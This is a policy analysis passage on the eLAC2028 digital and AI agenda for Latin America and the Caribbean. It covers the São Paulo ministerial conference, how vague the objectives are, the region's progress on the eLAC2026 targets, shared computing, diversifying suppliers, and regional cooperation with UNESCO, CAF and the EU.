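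ECLAC, the technical secretariat, helps organise the meetings, writes studies and collects the statistics. An agenda is a statement of shared priorities, not a treaty, so a government that ignores it faces no penalty. This probably helps explain why governments with very different politics keep approving new ones.

The board that served until December did not represent the region evenly. Under the rules in ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024), it should have had two members from each of four subregions. It had seven members: Chile (chair), Brazil, Colombia, Peru, Uruguay, the Dominican Republic, and Trinidad and Tobago. Neither Mexico nor any Central American country had a seat, although Guatemala and Honduras score among the lowest in ILIA and could gain a lot from shared resources.

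### The São Paulo conference

ECLAC and Brazil's science ministry organised the tenth conference, on 1 and 2 December. Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026) listed eight sessions, the first on digital sovereignty. The others covered connectivity, computing and data; digital government; AI in production; talent and work; inclusion and rights; AI and democracy; and AI governance.

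Twenty-four countries approved eLAC2028, and Brazil took over the chair, La Estrella de Panamá reported. Nine of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean were not part of the approval. The previous conference, in Santiago in November 2024, drew 23 countries from the region, according to ECLAC (2024), so participation has hardly changed.

As chair, Brazil can put shared computing high on the programme of work. It has nearly nine-tenths of the GPUs counted in ILIA 2026, so a regional computing network without it would be very small. But Brazil also needs its neighbours' machines less than any other country in the region does. If it offered researchers from other countries time on its planned supercomputers, that would be an early sign that it takes cooperation seriously.

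The new agenda has 36 objectives. The previous agenda, eLAC2026, had 38, so governments have not become much more selective. According to 24 Horas, the new objectives are meant to create the capacities and conditions for AI infrastructure and to deal with the economic and social changes that AI brings.

The agenda's emphasis has changed since eLAC2026. TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026) presented digital sovereignty as the region's priority, whereas in eLAC2026 the term appeared at the end of objective 19, as a reason to develop computing capacity. The agenda's title, which previously said just "digital", now also mentions AI.

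### What the objectives ask of governments

The agenda that eLAC2028 replaces is the best guide to what such objectives achieve. ECLAC introduced it in a November 2024 press release, *eLAC Begins a New Stage Centered on Concrete Actions and Projects*. Its objectives 10 to 15 dealt with AI and other new technologies, and objectives 3 and 19 included computing power.

| Objective in eLAC2026 | What countries agreed to do | Closest numerical target for 2026 |
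|---|---|---|
| 3. Digital infrastructure | Invest in networks, data centres and processing power for AI | 5G coverage, broadband use and speeds; none for processing power |
| 10. Ethical frameworks | Write guidelines and regulations that protect rights and allow innovation | None |
| 11. Well-being and production | Use AI in health, education, the environment and key industries | None |
| 12. Skills and knowledge | Invest in AI research, education and training | Share of people with digital skills of any kind |
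| 13. International collaboration | Join global and regional initiatives on AI | None |
| 14. Emerging technologies | Encourage the use of AI, quantum computing and connected devices | None |
| 15. Open innovation | Share software, AI models and data based on open standards | None |
| 19. Digital ecosystems | Link firms with universities and develop computing capacity | None |

Another target, on the number of "pioneers" in ILIA, concerned AI as a whole. None of these eight objectives specifies a responsible ministry, a sum of money or a deadline of its own. Under objective 7, governments are to secure enough resources for their digital policies, which leaves funding to national budgets, and most countries in the region have no explicit budget for AI. A government could report progress under objective 12 by founding a research institute or by running a weekend course.

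A verifiable objective would be more specific. Governments could promise, for example, that by December 2028 researchers in ten countries will be able to use 200 shared GPUs, with each member paying in proportion to its GDP. Anyone could then check how many GPUs were available, how many countries had access and which members had not paid. Ministers rarely agree to such terms at a two-day conference, but the board and the working groups could still include them in their programme of work for eLAC2028.

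### The targets for 2026

eLAC2026 did have ten numerical targets for the region.

| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered by 5G (average of 8 countries) | 36% | 72% |
| Households with fixed broadband | 66% | 70% |
| Average fixed broadband speed | 85 Mbps | 100 Mbps |
| Average mobile broadband speed | 28 Mbps | 33 Mbps |
| Countries that improve their rank in the UN's e-government index | 13 | 20 |
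| Companies that receive orders online | 50% | 52% |
| People with basic digital skills | 45% | 50% |
| People with advanced digital skills (average of 9 countries) | 14% | 20% |
| Countries with a cybersecurity strategy | 17 | 30 |
| Pioneers in ILIA | 3 | 6 |

The region missed the last target by a wide margin. ILIA 2026 still has three pioneers, and Colombia, the next country, is 3.2 points below the 60-point cutoff used in 2025. The target was also badly chosen, because ILIA's scores are relative. Colombia could improve considerably and still get no closer to 60 if Chile and Brazil also improved.

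The 5G target also seems out of reach. ILIA 2026 puts average coverage at 28% across 20 countries, including all eight in the target. If those eight had reached 72%, the simple average would be at least 28.8%, even with no 5G in the other 12. If the 28% is weighted by population, the eight are further from the target, because they have about three-quarters of the people. They may still have made good progress from their starting point. For example, if coverage averaged 10% in the other 12 countries, a simple average of 28% would put the eight at about 55%, well above where they started. Some of ILIA's coverage figures may also be a year or so old.

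Even where the region meets a target, eLAC may not be the cause. Broadband gets faster because telephone companies compete and replace old equipment, and online sales could easily rise by two percentage points in three years without any regional agenda. To find out what eLAC added, someone would have to ask governments which decisions they made differently because of it.

ECLAC presented a report in São Paulo that follows up on eLAC2026 and sets out the basis for eLAC2028. As secretariat, ECLAC knows the agenda better than any outsider, but it is also evaluating work it helps to run. Unless delegates had seen the findings beforehand, they had only two days at most to apply them to the new agenda.

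### What eLAC has produced

Its most useful products so far are tools and training for officials. Llinás Vargas reported that the working group on AI has a guide for public bodies that want to use the technology. The guide divides a project into three phases and ten steps, with questions to answer, minimum documents to produce and points at which to decide whether to continue. An agency first has to define the problem and compare AI with other solutions. For example, a town hall that wants a chatbot to explain building permits might find at this stage that a clearer form would be enough.

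ECLAC's digital laboratory has developed a self-assessment for firms, methods for regulatory sandboxes, and a simulator that shows how digitalisation might affect different parts of an economy. Its school trains civil servants, with courses planned for Uruguay and Jamaica in 2026. The Digital Development Observatory publishes more than 83 indicators on 33 countries, 15 of them on AI. ILIA covers only 20 countries, so the Observatory's wider coverage matters most for the small Caribbean states that ILIA leaves out.

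ECLAC has also studied "data embassies", which are servers abroad where a state keeps copies of its records under its own law. Estonia has one in Luxembourg. For a Caribbean island that loses power in hurricanes, a data embassy in a neighbouring country could be a fairly cheap way to protect land registers and medical records, although this form of digital sovereignty would depend on other countries.

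Countries can copy nearly all of this. It costs little, and a small ministry could not easily produce it alone. eLAC2028 therefore has a good chance of delivering more guides, courses and statistics. A shared computing network is much less likely unless a development bank or a large member such as Brazil pays for it. To learn whether the guides help, ECLAC should count how many agencies use them and how many projects they changed.

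### Several suppliers

At the conference, Llinás urged countries to have several technology partners. The advice is sound, but the number of companies is a poor measure of independence. Latam-GPT has depended on Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which the United States government could restrict at once.

*Respuestas políticas frente a la interdependencia digital* (Pomares, 2026), a presentation on how countries respond to digital dependence, gives two relevant examples. In June 2026 President Trump issued a directive on priority access to the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Those without priority may have to wait. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to use Chinese chips but ended up training on Nvidia's. A ministry that uses one American and one Chinese model may therefore depend on the same American chip designer for future versions of both. But if it has downloaded the Chinese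 model, it can keep using that version.

Using several suppliers also costs money. Suppose a tax office pays $1 million a year for one AI system and $150,000 a year to test a second one and train staff to use it. The office is paying 15% more to have a backup, which may be reasonable for a tax office but wasteful for a tourism board. It is cheaper to keep records in a format that other systems can read, require a contract that allows a change of supplier, and test an open-weight model as a reserve. Governments could write such a contract once and share it through eLAC.

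The great powers' offers work against this. Since July 2025 the US government has promoted exports of complete American packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In May 2025 China offered the region a credit line of 66 billion yuan, about $9 billion, for many kinds of development projects, and Huawei and iFlytek are partners in Brazil's supercomputing plan. A package from one country is convenient because the parts work together and often come with finance, but it also makes any one part harder to replace later.

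Brazil is a large enough customer to take offers from both the United States and China. Smaller countries have less choice, and some have made commitments that narrow it further. In a trade framework announced in November 2025, Argentina promised the United States not to discriminate against American digital services. It can still buy from others, but it would have difficulty favouring local companies, as a policy of capturing value might require. Paraguay and Guatemala recognise Taiwan rather than Beijing, so they can hardly count on Chinese state credit.

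### One voice abroad

Llinás also asked for a single regional voice. This would have most influence in bodies where each country has a vote, including many that set standards. The region's 33 countries have 17% of the votes in the UN General Assembly, for example. A common position would have much less influence on large AI companies, because the region's six largest economies made only 1.56% of the world's AI purchases in 2023.

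The region's governments have considerable political differences. In September 2024 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected the UN's Pact for the Future, which includes the Global Digital Compact. Less than two months later, eLAC2026 opened by citing that compact as a foundation for digital cooperation. Governments also disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, as El Salvador's law and Brazil's bill show. In 2018, half of the 12 members of UNASUR, the South American bloc, stopped participating, largely over politics.

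eLAC's board may represent the agenda in other forums, but the rules require it to consult all the members before it names representatives. That protects small countries, though it also gives a reluctant government a chance to slow things down.

It is more realistic for the countries to speak with a single voice on subjects where they want the same thing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could import, including nearly all of Latin America and the Caribbean. Milei and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, agree on very little, but both would have had reason to object to the limits, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. No government in the region is likely to oppose better testing of models in Spanish and Portuguese. A common position on liability, taxes or China would probably be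 too vague to influence anyone.

### The ethics roadmap and the alliance with Europe

eLAC2028 is not the region's only agreement on AI. Twenty countries had already agreed on a plan for ethical AI that includes a new expert group to combat disinformation, as the science news site SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. The plan seems to belong to a series of ministerial meetings on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the development bank CAF have supported since 2023, outside eLAC.

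The roadmap and eLAC cover some of the same subjects. eLAC2026 already had an objective on ethical frameworks and another on disinformation, and the São Paulo conference had sessions on democracy and governance. But the roadmap is narrower, because it deals with how governments and companies should use AI, while eLAC also covers networks, computing and productivity. It would be simplest for eLAC's working group on AI to adopt the roadmap's ethical work instead of repeating it.

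The EU–LAC Digital Alliance, which also supported the 2025 edition of ILIA, is a partnership between the European Union and countries in the region. They launched it in Bogotá in March 2023 with an initial €145 million from EU institutions and member states, or about €4.4 million per country if shared equally among 33 countries. The alliance organises talks between officials and supports projects in fields such as connectivity, cybersecurity and AI.

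The alliance and eLAC are closely connected. In November 2024 the alliance held its high-level dialogues on AI and connectivity at ECLAC's headquarters in the same week as the ministerial conference, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on electronic commerce. Llinás's April 2026 presentation lists those dialogues as part of eLAC's own work. Holding the meetings together saves travel and lets officials take ideas from one to the next. It also brings Europe closer to eLAC's secretariat than a region seeking several partners might want any one of them to be.

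Europe is useful as a third partner because it has money for cooperation and long experience of regulating technology, but it offers less help in escaping dependence on American hardware, since European developers also train on Nvidia's chips. Each new partnership also adds meetings and reports. A large government can assign these to different teams, but in a small Caribbean state the same two or three officials may be responsible for eLAC, the ethics roadmap, the European alliance and the country's own AI policy.
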